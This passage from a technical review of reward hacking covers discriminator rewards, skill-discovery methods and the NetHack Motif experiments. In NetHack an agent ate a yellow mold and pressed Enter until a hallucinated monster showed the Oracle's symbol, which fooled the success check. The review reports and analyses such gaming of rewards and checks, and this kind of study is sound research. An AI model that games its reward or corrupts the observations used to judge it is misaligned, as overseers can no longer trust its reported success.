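The formula may explain why, although Cui and colleagues did not test this. The average of A over the student's possible next tokens is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, so it can't be positive. If the student gives a token in an ordinary proof step a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, A is −0.69. After a thousand repetitions of "T 10", both models may predict the next one with a probability of 0.99, which makes A zero. The loop gets close to the highest possible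 average because both models give its tokens about the same probabilities. Rewarding a model for its own confidence can cause a similar collapse.

If the target is agreement with the teacher, the system computes it exactly, and the fault is an objective gap. Retraining the teacher to predict the student's latest answers would make the problem worse, because the teacher would learn to predict the loops better. A larger teacher did not solve the problem. The researchers found a similar pattern with teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters.

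Two changes helped while the teacher stayed frozen. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the training loss raised average accuracy on four test sets from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already trained on worked solutions raised it to 16.4%, partly because that student was better from the outset. That student also rarely produced loops, so the reward had few to reinforce. Cui and colleagues caution that they tested only small models, and only on mathematics.

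### A discriminator that restrains another reward

A retrained discriminator can also limit the exploitation of a separate, frozen reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords under a live melody without knowing the upcoming notes. Frozen networks scored how well the chords fitted the melody. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords, which fitted well but were dull. One musician said of an earlier system trained on similar rewards that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

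Wu and colleagues trained a discriminator to compare the policy's chords with those in real songs, and added −ln(1 − D) to the existing reward. This reduced the reward for repetitive chords, because real songs are more varied. Averaged over three training runs, the effective number of distinct chord patterns rose from 20.9 to 25.5, compared with 27.9 in the real songs, and the fit with the melody did not worsen. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system above the earlier one for speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Those ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the two systems also differed in their training data and a bonus for varied output.

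The discriminator needed little retraining, updating at 67 of the 1,000 training steps. It updated every fifth step for the first 200 steps, and afterwards only when its average reward to the policy over three steps exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a discriminator output D of about 0.63. The researchers limited the updates to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy.

It was also not enough by itself. The full reward included fixed penalties for silence, early stopping, repetition and invalid output. When Wu and colleagues removed them all, the policy exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that broke the basic format for writing chords. A discriminator should recognise such sequences easily, because no real song contains them. But −ln(1 − D) never falls below zero, so the discriminator can only withhold its own reward, and the policy may have gained more from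 the other networks than it lost. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output made the sequences valid again.

### What retraining can repair

Retraining affects only the estimation gap. It adds examples from the states the policy now visits and labels them by the same rule as before, so the network's output moves closer to its target in those states. The correction still comes only after the policy has visited an overrated state and received some undeserved reward.

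Retraining the discriminator doesn't change the objective gap, because the labels define the target. Suppose a robot holds the mug above the coaster, exactly in line with the camera, so the image looks like success. More images from that camera won't help, even if a person labels them, because the person sees the same picture. The designers need a second camera, which changes what the reward model estimates.

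Retraining a reward model on faulty labels can even remove the protection that freezing it can provide. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward contains a bonus they can exploit. One of its baselines trains a reward model on early data, before the agent has found the bonus, and then freezes the model. According to the paper, a model that kept training on the observed reward would learn the bonus too. Freezing works in tasks where the early data already reflects the true reward, and fails in others.

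Retraining does not always close the estimation gap either. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-to-video model against a network that scores unfinished videos in compressed form. With a frozen scorer, the reward rose over 1,000 steps while a benchmark score for motion fell from 68 to 28. With a scorer retrained on the generator's latest videos, the motion score reached 84 at step 350 but fell to 17 by step 450. A lower learning rate only delayed the fall. The scorer may have lacked the capacity to detect the problem, or the generator may have changed too quickly for the scorer to keep up.

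The version that avoided collapse used the same starting point and changed only the generator's objective. The new objective stops rewarding a video once its score matches that of a real video for the same prompt, so the generator gains nothing from scores that no real video would get. It also keeps the generated video's internal features close to the real one's. At step 600, the motion score was 87.

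Su and colleagues also describe an objective gap in any discriminator that only separates real videos from generated ones. It learns to recognise realness, but a real video can still be shaky or completely static. They therefore added real videos labelled as low quality and trained the scorer to rank them below good ones. These labels contain information about what people want that generated videos could not supply, however many were used. But the labels cover only the qualities that someone chose to label, and the final model still scored lower than the original on image quality (64.4 compared with 67.9).

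## Skills that a classifier can tell apart and a person cannot

In skill learning, the discriminator only has to tell the policy's own behaviours apart, and the policy receives more reward when the discriminator succeeds. The discriminators used for imitation and distillation instead compare a policy with an outside example, such as an expert, a teacher or a real video. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known skill-learning method of this kind, DIAYN. It follows the familiar scheme in which the system draws a code z, the policy acts on it for a whole episode, and the discriminator predicts the code. DIAYN's discriminator makes a separate prediction from each state, so the policy receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z) at every step.

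The policy receives no task reward, but it gets a small bonus for choosing its actions at random, because a skill that moves unpredictably has to stay well away from the others to remain recognisable. The discriminator sees states but not actions, so a robot arm can't make its skills distinguishable by squeezing a cup with different forces if the cup doesn't move.

Eysenbach and colleagues keep all codes equally likely because an earlier method, which learned how often to draw each code, soon drew only a handful. It gave most of the practice to codes that were already distinct. With equal probabilities the term −log p(z) is a constant, but without it every reward would be zero or negative. The agent would then do best to end the episode as early as possible, just like an imitation learner whose reward is ln D.

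On two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a weak car up a hill, the method found several distinct skills that solved the task without ever receiving the task's reward. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Ant, a four-legged robot, learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a second policy that only chose which skill to run next. It learned to take HalfCheetah over hurdles and Ant through five waypoints in order, and did better than three standard learning methods.

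"Diversity Is All You Need" acknowledges that a slight difference between states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, and it uses the randomness bonus to address this. It calculates that with the bonus, the best skills in a grid world, or very nearly the best, divide the cells evenly among themselves. The classifier's reward alone doesn't require this, because two skills that sit still in neighbouring cells earn the same full 1 bit as two that split the grid.

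### Sixteen poses and sixteen destinations

Consider a robot with 16 equally likely codes. In one solution, each code makes it stand still with its knee at a different angle, and the angles are 0.01 radians (about half a degree) apart. In the other, each code sends it to a different destination, and the destinations lie along a road, ten metres apart. If the classifier is always right, both solutions earn

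log₂ 1 − log₂(1/16) = 4 bits

A person watching the first robot would see sixteen copies of the same stance.

Sensor noise makes the poses much harder to tell apart than the destinations. Suppose the knee sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, equal to the gap between neighbouring poses. Even the best possible classifier then confuses neighbours, and the mutual information between code and reading falls to about 2.1 bits, or an effective 4.3 skills. With errors of 0.05 radians, it falls to about 0.4 bits. The destinations keep nearly all of their 4 bits even if the position sensor is off by a metre, because one metre is small compared with ten.

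The noise has to be set separately for each sensor, because it determines how much reward each kind of difference earns. If the position sensor had errors of 50 metres and the knee sensor errors of 0.01 radians, the poses would earn 2.1 bits and the destinations 0.4. A classifier can also remove much of the noise by averaging. If the errors are independent from step to step, averaging over 100 steps of a held pose cuts them tenfold, and with errors of 0.05 radians the classifier recovers about 3 of the 4 bits.

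DIAYN's random actions make the knee tremble, which acts a little like sensor noise. But the tremble pushes the poses apart by only a few times its own size, and that may still be too little for anyone to care about.

In the noiseless case, the classifier's probabilities are exact, the variational lower bound equals the true mutual information, and the policy has reached the maximum of the stated objective. The fault is therefore mainly an objective gap. Training also favors poses over distant destinations because the classifier's reward is given at every step. A robot that settles into its pose within the first 5 steps of a 200-step episode receives 4 bits on nearly every step. A robot on its way to a distant destination first passes through places that it shares with other skills, where the reward is lower because the classifier can't yet be sure which skill it is seeing.

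Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give the general reason. For any reversible transformation f of the state,

I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z)

so stretching a millimetre into a kilometre leaves the score unchanged. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, add a diagnosis of what happens in training. Once the states visited by two skills no longer overlap, the objective offers no reason to move them further apart, and neural networks easily detect minute numerical differences. The skills may therefore stop diverging almost as soon as they begin.

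### Static and near-identical skills

The robots in later experiments often did learn only poses. Park and colleagues trained 16 skills in Ant and HalfCheetah for 200,000 episodes with DIAYN and with a related method, DADS. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS to learn skills with predictable outcomes. Its network predicts the next state from the current state and the code, whereas DIAYN's guesses the code from the state. The reward is high when the network predicts the next state much better from the code that was drawn than from other random codes. This reward also estimates a mutual information, so, like DIAYN's, it does not depend on distance. According to Park and colleagues, both methods failed to take the robots to different places and found only posing skills.

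This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 result, in which HalfCheetah learned to run. Differences in implementation or settings may explain it. The objective allows either outcome because it rewards running and posing equally when the classifier identifies the skill correctly, so the 2018 successes may have depended on details that the reward doesn't control.

This neglect of surroundings is easier to see in tasks that involve handling objects. In three tasks with a robot arm and one object on a table, DIAYN and DADS varied the arm's position and ignored the object. Park and colleagues also trained 16 skills in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. They made 50 runs with randomly drawn skills and counted the tasks completed at least once. DIAYN's skills completed 4 tasks on average and DADS's completed none, while those of the new method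 described below completed 10.

Moving robots can also have degenerate skills. In *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot whose skills were directions for a planner to choose among. The discriminator took as input sequences of states predicted by a learned world model. The paper describes how a policy could signal its code by lifting one limb either 9 or 10 centimetres at a particular moment. The difference hardly affects the gait, but an accurate world model can predict it confidently and the discriminator can detect it. In one of the trained policies, different codes all produced what looked like the same clockwise turn, even though the policy received a reward for mutual information.

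### Changing what the classifier sees

To address this, Xie and colleagues added noise to the discriminator's input. Like a poor knee sensor, the noise hides small differences between motions, so the more they add, the more two motions have to differ before the discriminator can tell them apart. They show images of the collapsed skills learned without noise but don't measure diversity at several noise levels, so their evidence illustrates the problem better than it shows that noise solves it.

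Designers can also hide the trivial differences from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only Ant's centre of mass in one version of the waypoint task, so that skills could earn reward only by moving the body, and the results improved. In the tasks with an arm and an object, Park and colleagues found that the older methods mostly failed unless the discriminator received only the object's coordinates. This remedy works because the designers already know what they want to vary, and unsupervised skill learning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

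In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared several choices of input on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They trained 100 skills with each choice, ran every skill for 20 seconds, and divided the range of each velocity and tilt measurement into 50 bins. They measured coverage as the share of bins the robot reached, averaged over the measurements.

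| Input to the discriminator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, one for each group | 58.7% |

Adding the joints to a single discriminator gave it more information but more than halved the coverage. The reward rose faster than in the other three versions even though most of the skills stood still in different poses, which Cui and colleagues call reward hacking. Choosing a version by its reward curve alone would have meant picking the worst of the four.

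One remedy gives each of three groups of measurements its own discriminator and rewards the policy with the average of their scores. With 100 codes, a perfect score is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the robots differ only in their joint angles, one discriminator scores 6.6 bits and the other two score zero, so the average is 2.2. To get a higher reward, the robots must also differ in how they tilt and move.

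The coverage measure ignores joint positions, which puts the third version at a disadvantage because part of its reward is for joint variety. But the version with three discriminators also receives reward for joint variety, and it still came first. Cui and colleagues ran the resulting skills on a real A1 robot. Grouping the measurements doesn't remove the underlying fault, because a robot could still satisfy the velocity discriminator with a hundred barely different speeds. It also relies on the designers to know which measurements belong together, and the paper lists less reliance on expert knowledge as a goal for future work.

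### Paying for distance

Another line of work changes the reward so that larger differences earn more. The code z becomes a direction, written as a list of numbers, and a learned network φ turns each state into a point in the same space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

which measures how far the point moved in the direction of the code. The intermediate points cancel over an episode, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, the total displacement in that direction. A random television should therefore earn nothing on average, because pictures that have nothing to do with z don't move the point consistently in its direction.

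The network could inflate every reward by enlarging its numbers, so training imposes a limit:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

Two states can be no further apart in the learned space than they are under a chosen distance measure d, so the choice of d determines which skills earn high reward.

A method from 2022 used the straight-line distance between state measurements. This distance makes legged robots travel, but it counts a movement of the arm as much as an equal movement of the object. In the kitchen experiment, the method covered only 2 of the 13 tasks, fewer than DIAYN. Park and colleagues replaced the straight-line distance with a learned one that is large for transitions the current skills rarely produce. A density model predicts the next state as a bell curve, and the distance is the squared deviation from the prediction, scaled by the predicted variance. Moving the arm soon becomes common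 and brings little reward, whereas moving an object stays rare until the robot masters it.

The density model trains alongside the policy, so the reward shifts as skills develop. After about 4,000 episodes in the kitchen, the learned distance was large for sliding open a cabinet. Once the robot could do that, the distance shrank, and the robot moved on to lifting the kettle and opening the microwave. Park and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the straight-line distance, such as rescaling each measurement by how much it usually varies, but none taught the arm to handle objects. They note that their method may miss slow skills because it favours large changes of state.

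*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023), the best-known distance-based method, defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. Consecutive states may therefore be at most 1 apart in the learned space. This distance also works for camera images, where straight-line distance between pixels means little.

In the example with sixteen codes, suppose the robot can reach any of the poses from its starting stance in 3 steps and walks 10 centimetres per step. If the code has length 1, a posing skill can earn at most 3 over an entire episode, so it no longer ties with a walking skill, which can earn up to 100 by walking ten metres and more by walking further.

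METRA replaces mutual information, which measures how well the states reveal the code, with a Wasserstein dependency measure. This is the average distance probability would have to move to turn the actual pairing of states and codes into a random one, so it keeps growing as the skills move apart.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around in the two hardest, where a four-legged robot and a humanoid learned from small camera images. (The researchers coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was.) Methods that reward curiosity had trouble even in the Ant environment, which has only 29 state measurements, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without travelling far.

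The number of steps is still a stand-in for what people want. Turning a stiff dial for 500 steps counts as a large distance even if the dial controls nothing, while two neighbouring buttons, one that starts a machine and one that stops it, are only a few steps apart. Distance in the learned space is also the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction. If a robot can fall off a table in 5 steps and needs 200 to climb back, the table and the floor are at most 5 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the choice of distance determines which behaviours the agent prioritises learning.

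### Whether mutual information was the problem

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the standard explanation of METRA's success in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning). They point out that METRA's code applies a single penalty to all pairs of consecutive states, so the distance limit holds only on average, not for each pair. In a long training run with Ant, the average squared distance between consecutive states settled at 0.988, just under the limit of 1, while individual distances spread out on both sides.

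They show that when the limit is applied on average, the objective that trains φ is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions. In an Ant experiment, they replaced METRA's objective for φ with this bound and got the same performance. They conclude that Wasserstein distance isn't needed to explain the learned space.

The policy's reward is a different matter. A reward for mutual information would have two terms:

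(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz − log E[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)]

where the average is over random codes z′. The second term subtracts the credit that the same movement would earn under other codes. METRA leaves it out. Suppose there are just two codes, +1 and −1, and the point moves by x in the direction of its code. With both terms, the reward is 0.57 nats at x = 1, 0.68 at x = 2 and 0.69 at x = 5, where it has practically reached its ceiling of ln 2. Without the second term, it is 1, 2 and 5. The second term is what makes further movement worthless once the code is clear, and Zheng and colleagues call it an anti-exploration term.

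They built a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which trains φ on the information bound and rewards the policy with only the first term. On six tasks it performed about as well as METRA, with each method ahead on some. When they restored the second term, so that the policy maximised mutual information alone, the method failed to discover skills in Ant. The form of φ mattered too, and three alternatives to the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) performed disastrously.

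Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that maximising mutual information can still work. The claim is defensible, since their theory describes METRA's reward as a lower bound on one mutual information minus another. But the ablation supports the critics on how to reward the policy. Mutual information is a good guide for learning to represent states, but it is a poor reward for the policy unless something else rewards the policy for continuing to move.

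### A distance from a language model

Rho and colleagues tried to measure the distance between states by meaning. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, describes each state in words. A second network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two states depends on the angle between their lists. The agent gets no reward for a movement that leaves the description unchanged.

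A test of the method used a simulated arm that started as far as possible from a cube. Across 200 random skills run after training, the arm moved the cube by 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the next best method. The three other distance-based methods, including METRA, also moved the cube, but DIAYN and DADS did not.

The lead is partly due to the instructions. Rho and colleagues told the language model to describe the distance between arm and cube until the cube moved, and from then on to describe how far the cube had travelled. The other methods received all the measurements and no hint that the cube mattered. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that building a designer's preferences into the reward helps than that a language model recognises meaningful behaviour unaided. The method also returns to a frozen reward model, because neither the language model nor the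 second network trains alongside the policy. A trivial change of state that greatly changes the wording would therefore keep earning reward.

### Too little reward in new places

Skill discriminators also make the opposite error: they can fail to recognize a distinct skill when it reaches an unfamiliar state. This is the same estimation gap that drives policies back from such states. With 128 codes, a skill that ends in a familiar place earns log₂ 128, or 7 bits, if the discriminator identifies it with certainty. If the same skill ends one step further on, in a place new to the discriminator, it may earn nothing, even though no other skill goes there.

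A low reward can mean either that the discriminator lacks data or that the skills really do overlap. To tell these apart, Strouse and colleagues train several discriminators q₁, …, q_N from different starting weights and add a bonus for their disagreement:

H[average of the qᵢ] − average of H[qᵢ]

With two discriminators and two codes, if the skills overlap in a familiar place, both discriminators give each code a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the bonus, which is the difference between them, is zero. In a new place, one discriminator may give the codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is still 0.5 for each code, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each discriminator's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The bonus is therefore 0.53 bits, and it shrinks as the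 discriminators train on the new place and their predictions converge.

The first test was a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps per episode, enough to reach any cell except one, so it could learn at most 103 skills. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. With the disagreement bonus, they learned about three times as many, and around 90 in the best runs. These figures come from the better half of 20 runs for each method. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well. Training several discriminators without rewarding disagreement helped only slightly.

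Counting how often an agent visits each state is easy in a grid but not in a video game. On 57 Atari games, Strouse and colleagues compared the disagreement bonus with random network distillation, the novelty reward from the curiosity experiments. The disagreement bonus raised the effective number of skills. Random network distillation did not help, and its best weight was about zero. The researchers suggest that general novelty rewards suit tasks with a fixed reward, whereas a skill discriminator's reward keeps changing.

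In the grid, every cell is a separate place, so more mutual information means more places reached. On Atari, the extra information could come from trivial differences on the screen. Strouse and colleagues recognise that the value of additional skills isn't obvious, and they checked two other measures. Agents with the bonus saw more of the games during training, and a policy that switched randomly between those agents' skills scored more points. The bonus corrects how the policy maximises mutual information, and in these games that happened to produce useful skills.

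Kim, Lee and colleagues later tested the bonus in harder mazes in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023), some with a simple moving point and others with Ant. The table gives the share of a 10 × 10 grid that the learned skills reached, averaged over 10 runs, for DIAYN, the disagreement bonus and their new method.

| Maze | DIAYN | Disagreement bonus | Guide skill |
|---|---|---|---|
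| Point, Y-shaped | 69.8% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| Point, S-shaped | 52.8% | 61.3% | 88.5% |
| Point, bottleneck | 52.4% | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Ant, empty | 72.7% | 70.1% | 98.9% |
| Ant, U-shaped | 46.8% | 45.8% | 68.3% |
| Ant, Π-shaped | 22.5% | 22.9% | 39.0% |

In the Ant mazes, the discriminators received only the robot's position, so skills could not have earned reward by holding different poses. The low coverage must have another cause, and adding the disagreement bonus did not improve or worsen coverage. Kim and colleagues explain that the first skills to reach a new area collect the bonus, which disappears as the discriminators learn the area, leaving no bonus to draw out the skills that are stuck elsewhere.

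Their own method runs every skill, continues each run with random steps, and picks as a guide the skill whose random steps ended in the emptiest region. Skills that the discriminator recognises poorly then receive a penalty for acting differently from the guide. The penalty shrinks as they become recognisable and stops once the discriminator is confident enough, so they follow the guide into the new area and then spread out there. The method reached more of the maze than the disagreement bonus in all six cases, but in the hardest one it left 61% of the grid unvisited.

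## A language model's preferences as intrinsic reward in NetHack

Rho and colleagues used a language model's descriptions to measure how far apart two states are. In the earlier *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked a language model which of two events is better for the player and turned the answers into an intrinsic reward. They tested this method on NetHack, a dungeon game drawn with text symbols. In one task, the agent collected its reward by changing what it saw on the screen instead of doing the task.

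To win NetHack, a player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and escape with it. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games. The makers of the NetHack Learning Environment, the standard version for training agents, considered winning out of reach and defined seven smaller tasks, such as collecting gold or finding a character called the Oracle. Meta AI's *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes these as "only proxy tasks".

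### From comparisons to a reward

On 10% to 20% of its screens, NetHack shows a short message, such as "You find a hidden door." Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents trained on the game score and grouped them into 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 2, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which message showed more progress, and let it answer that neither did. They prompted it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

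A small network then learned to give each message a score r that reproduces these choices. If Llama 2 chose the first message, the loss is the same pairwise loss that trained the discriminator in the GPT-5-Chat experiment:

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

If the language model chose neither, the loss is the average of −ln σ(r₁ − r₂) and −ln σ(r₂ − r₁), which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Klissarov and colleagues then froze the network, rescaled its scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, set those below the median to zero, and reduced the reward for repeated messages:

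rⁱ = r/N³ if r is at least the median, otherwise 0

Here N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the reward for the first, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. A message's total reward in an episode is therefore at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, or about 1.2, times its first reward.

Without this adjustment the method failed. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent had no actions for using them. The agent ended up in endless loops, seeking things it could not achieve. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues later got the method to work without the count in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). They showed the language model pairs of whole sequences, told it to avoid repetitive ones, and kept collecting its preferences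 while the agent trained. Performance collapsed if they fixed the preferences before training or if the reward depended on a single observation.

The frozen reward also contained obvious errors. Its highest-scoring messages included "The door opens." and "You descend the stairs.", but also "It's a wall." Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages. In one of their sample answers, Llama 2 treated a staircase leading up as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon.

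### Results on the score and the stairs

An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. An agent trained on the sum of both did better still, sometimes scoring twice as high as the agents that had supplied the messages. The intrinsic reward was not independent of the score, because the agents that supplied the messages had trained on the score and the prompt mentioned it. Removing the hints about good play from the prompt made the agent do worse, but it still did well.

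The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon and killed its own pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would earn the agent more. The agent trained on the intrinsic reward stayed alive longer and killed its pet in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied widely between runs.

In three other tasks, the agent received the task reward only when it reached the second, third or fourth level. On the second-level task, random network distillation eventually outperformed Motif. On the other two, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, with or without random network distillation, while agents trained with Motif made substantial progress, even when its intrinsic reward was their only reward.

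### Finding the Oracle without leaving the first level

The Oracle is between the fifth and ninth levels, and the agent gets 50 points for standing next to it. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded in about 30% of episodes when it combined the intrinsic and task rewards.

Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never went past the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It then killed the mold and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random other characters from the game. The agent stood next to a monster without attacking it until the monster appeared as the Oracle, and the environment declared the task complete. The 30% is the rate of declared successes, nearly all of which must have been hallucinations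 because the real Oracle is never on the first level.

In D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the success check reports success if a cell around the agent on the displayed map contains the Oracle's symbol.

A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that the trick could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so an agent would need about 137 changes of appearance for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that many turns beside a monster. One of Motif's two lead authors replied in the discussion under the post that the agent had learned to press "Enter", which changes the hallucinated appearance without any game time passing, so the monster can't attack. With a 1 in 385 chance each time, a thousand presses would give about a 93% chance of seeing the Oracle.

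### Which reward the agent fooled

The hallucination falsely triggered the success check, a few lines of ordinary code that provide the task's own reward. It could not raise the learned reward, which is computed only from messages, because the false symbol appeared on the map. The check worked as written, since the Oracle's symbol was on the screen next to the agent. The fault is an objective gap in a hand-written reward, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the Oracle and the check tests what the screen shows.

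The learned reward still mattered, because the agent found the trick only when it received both rewards. The table compares the main variants.

| Rewards | Prompt | Success check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | Original | No success |
| Intrinsic only | Default | Original | No success |
| Both | Default | Original | About 30%, by hallucinating |
| Both | Reworded | Original | Goes down to the real Oracle |
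| Both | Default | Excludes hallucination | Succeeds, but less often |

The last row is the best evidence that the check was at fault. Klissarov and colleagues changed the check to require that the agent was not hallucinating, but computed the intrinsic reward the same way. The agent could then succeed only by finding the real Oracle, which it sometimes did.

Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1. A success therefore added 500 to the total reward, while a message two standard deviations above average added 0.2 on its first appearance. Before its first success, the agent received no task reward and could learn only from the intrinsic reward. The weights suggest that the task reward would have outweighed the intrinsic reward once the agent had hallucinated the Oracle a few times.

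The intrinsic reward may also have led the agent towards the mold. Messages about killing monsters are among the messages it rewards most, as are two that ask whether to eat a corpse. An agent that kills and eats whatever it meets will eventually eat a yellow mold. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain how an agent could come across such a long chain of steps. The language model only compared messages before the agent's training began, so it did not propose the trick.

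### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour alone lead to misaligned behaviour when added together. In their explanation, the intrinsic reward gives the agent new abilities, which it uses to exploit the task reward.

The ablations support the claim about abilities. One baseline gave every message the same reward, which also encourages an agent to stay alive and see new messages. It made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task, so the language model's preferences must have contributed more than an incentive to survive. Rewards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also led to success much more consistently than rewards from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. If those successes were hallucinations too, the model that judged play better produced an agent more capable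 of exploitation.

The claim that each reward is aligned on its own is weaker. The agent trained on the task reward alone never received any reward, so its behaviour doesn't show what that reward encourages. D'Oro acknowledges that this agent counts as aligned only because it was incompetent. The success check would have rewarded any agent skilled enough to find the trick, however it gained that skill, so adding the rewards together exposed an existing flaw. Training an agent first on the intrinsic reward and then on the task reward alone would test this. If it still learned to hallucinate, the sum would not be essential.

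The route an agent takes depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the agent's skill. The reworded prompt asked Llama 2 for the same judgement in slightly different terms, called the descriptions "messages", and told the model to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on the resulting preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, although the success check would still have accepted a hallucination. The small change in preferences probably made the agent discover this route first, and the task reward then reinforced it.

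The two prompts led to about the same performance on the score task, so a designer who compared them only on that task would not have seen that one of them leads to hallucination on the Oracle task. D'Oro concludes that engineers can hardly predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

### Changing the observation instead of the fact

The success check works only if the screen shows what is actually in the dungeon. While the agent is sober, the Oracle's symbol appears beside it only if the Oracle is there. When the agent hallucinates, monsters appear as random symbols, so any monster beside it can look like the Oracle. Although the agent couldn't edit the check's code, it could change the input. D'Oro calls this wireheading, a term for obtaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

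The NetHack agent went a step further than a robot that fools its success classifier by holding a mug in line with the camera. The robot's camera still works normally, whereas the agent altered its own perception. Any reward computed from the same map would have the same weakness, even a learned reward that was perfectly accurate on games where the agent's perception was unaltered. As with the mug, more images of the same kind would not fix this, even if a person labeled them.

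The rest of the screen contains the necessary information, because the status line at the bottom shows "Hallu" while the agent hallucinates. The changed task rules out this condition. The fix was easy because the designers had seen the trick and the game displays the altered state. It wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting some other way of making the symbol appear.

### Later language-model rewards

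A reward trained alongside the agent might have prevented the failure. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system in which a language model evaluates the agent's own messages during training, so no messages from earlier agents are needed. The language model, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is too slow to evaluate every message. It labelled about 810,000 over 2 billion steps of play, and in the best version a classifier trained on these labels supplied the reward for the rest.

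This version matched Motif on the score and staircase tasks. It also performed well on the Oracle task, though somewhat worse than Motif. Zheng and colleagues included the Oracle task for completeness but noted that agents can solve it by reward hacking. Their success rate counts both real and hallucinated Oracles, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent explores better. Updating the intrinsic reward can correct misjudged messages, but it doesn't change how success is measured.

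Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed the task reward from training in *MaestroMotif*. They described five skills in words, such as going down stairs or trading with shopkeepers, and trained each one on a separate reward derived from a language model's preferences. For a new task, a language model wrote a program that chose which skill to run, without any further training. One task was to reach Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. The combined skills succeeded in 29% of attempts, compared with 2% for an agent trained for this task with Motif's method and 0% for an agent trained on the task reward plus the game score.

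The 29% is close to Motif's original 30%, but it is much better evidence that the agent found its way to the target. The target is a dungeon level instead of a symbol beside the agent, and the skills were never rewarded for passing the test, so training could not have taught them to exploit the test's flaws.

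## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

In the NetHack experiments, a language model judged the play of a separate agent. Researchers have also trained language models on rewards computed from the models' own output. Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 if its final answer matches an answer key, or if its program passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new problem then needs its own answer or test. These are expensive to produce in expert fields, and many open-ended tasks have no single right answer. Rewarding confidence requires only the problems, but it relies on the model being right more often when it is sure.

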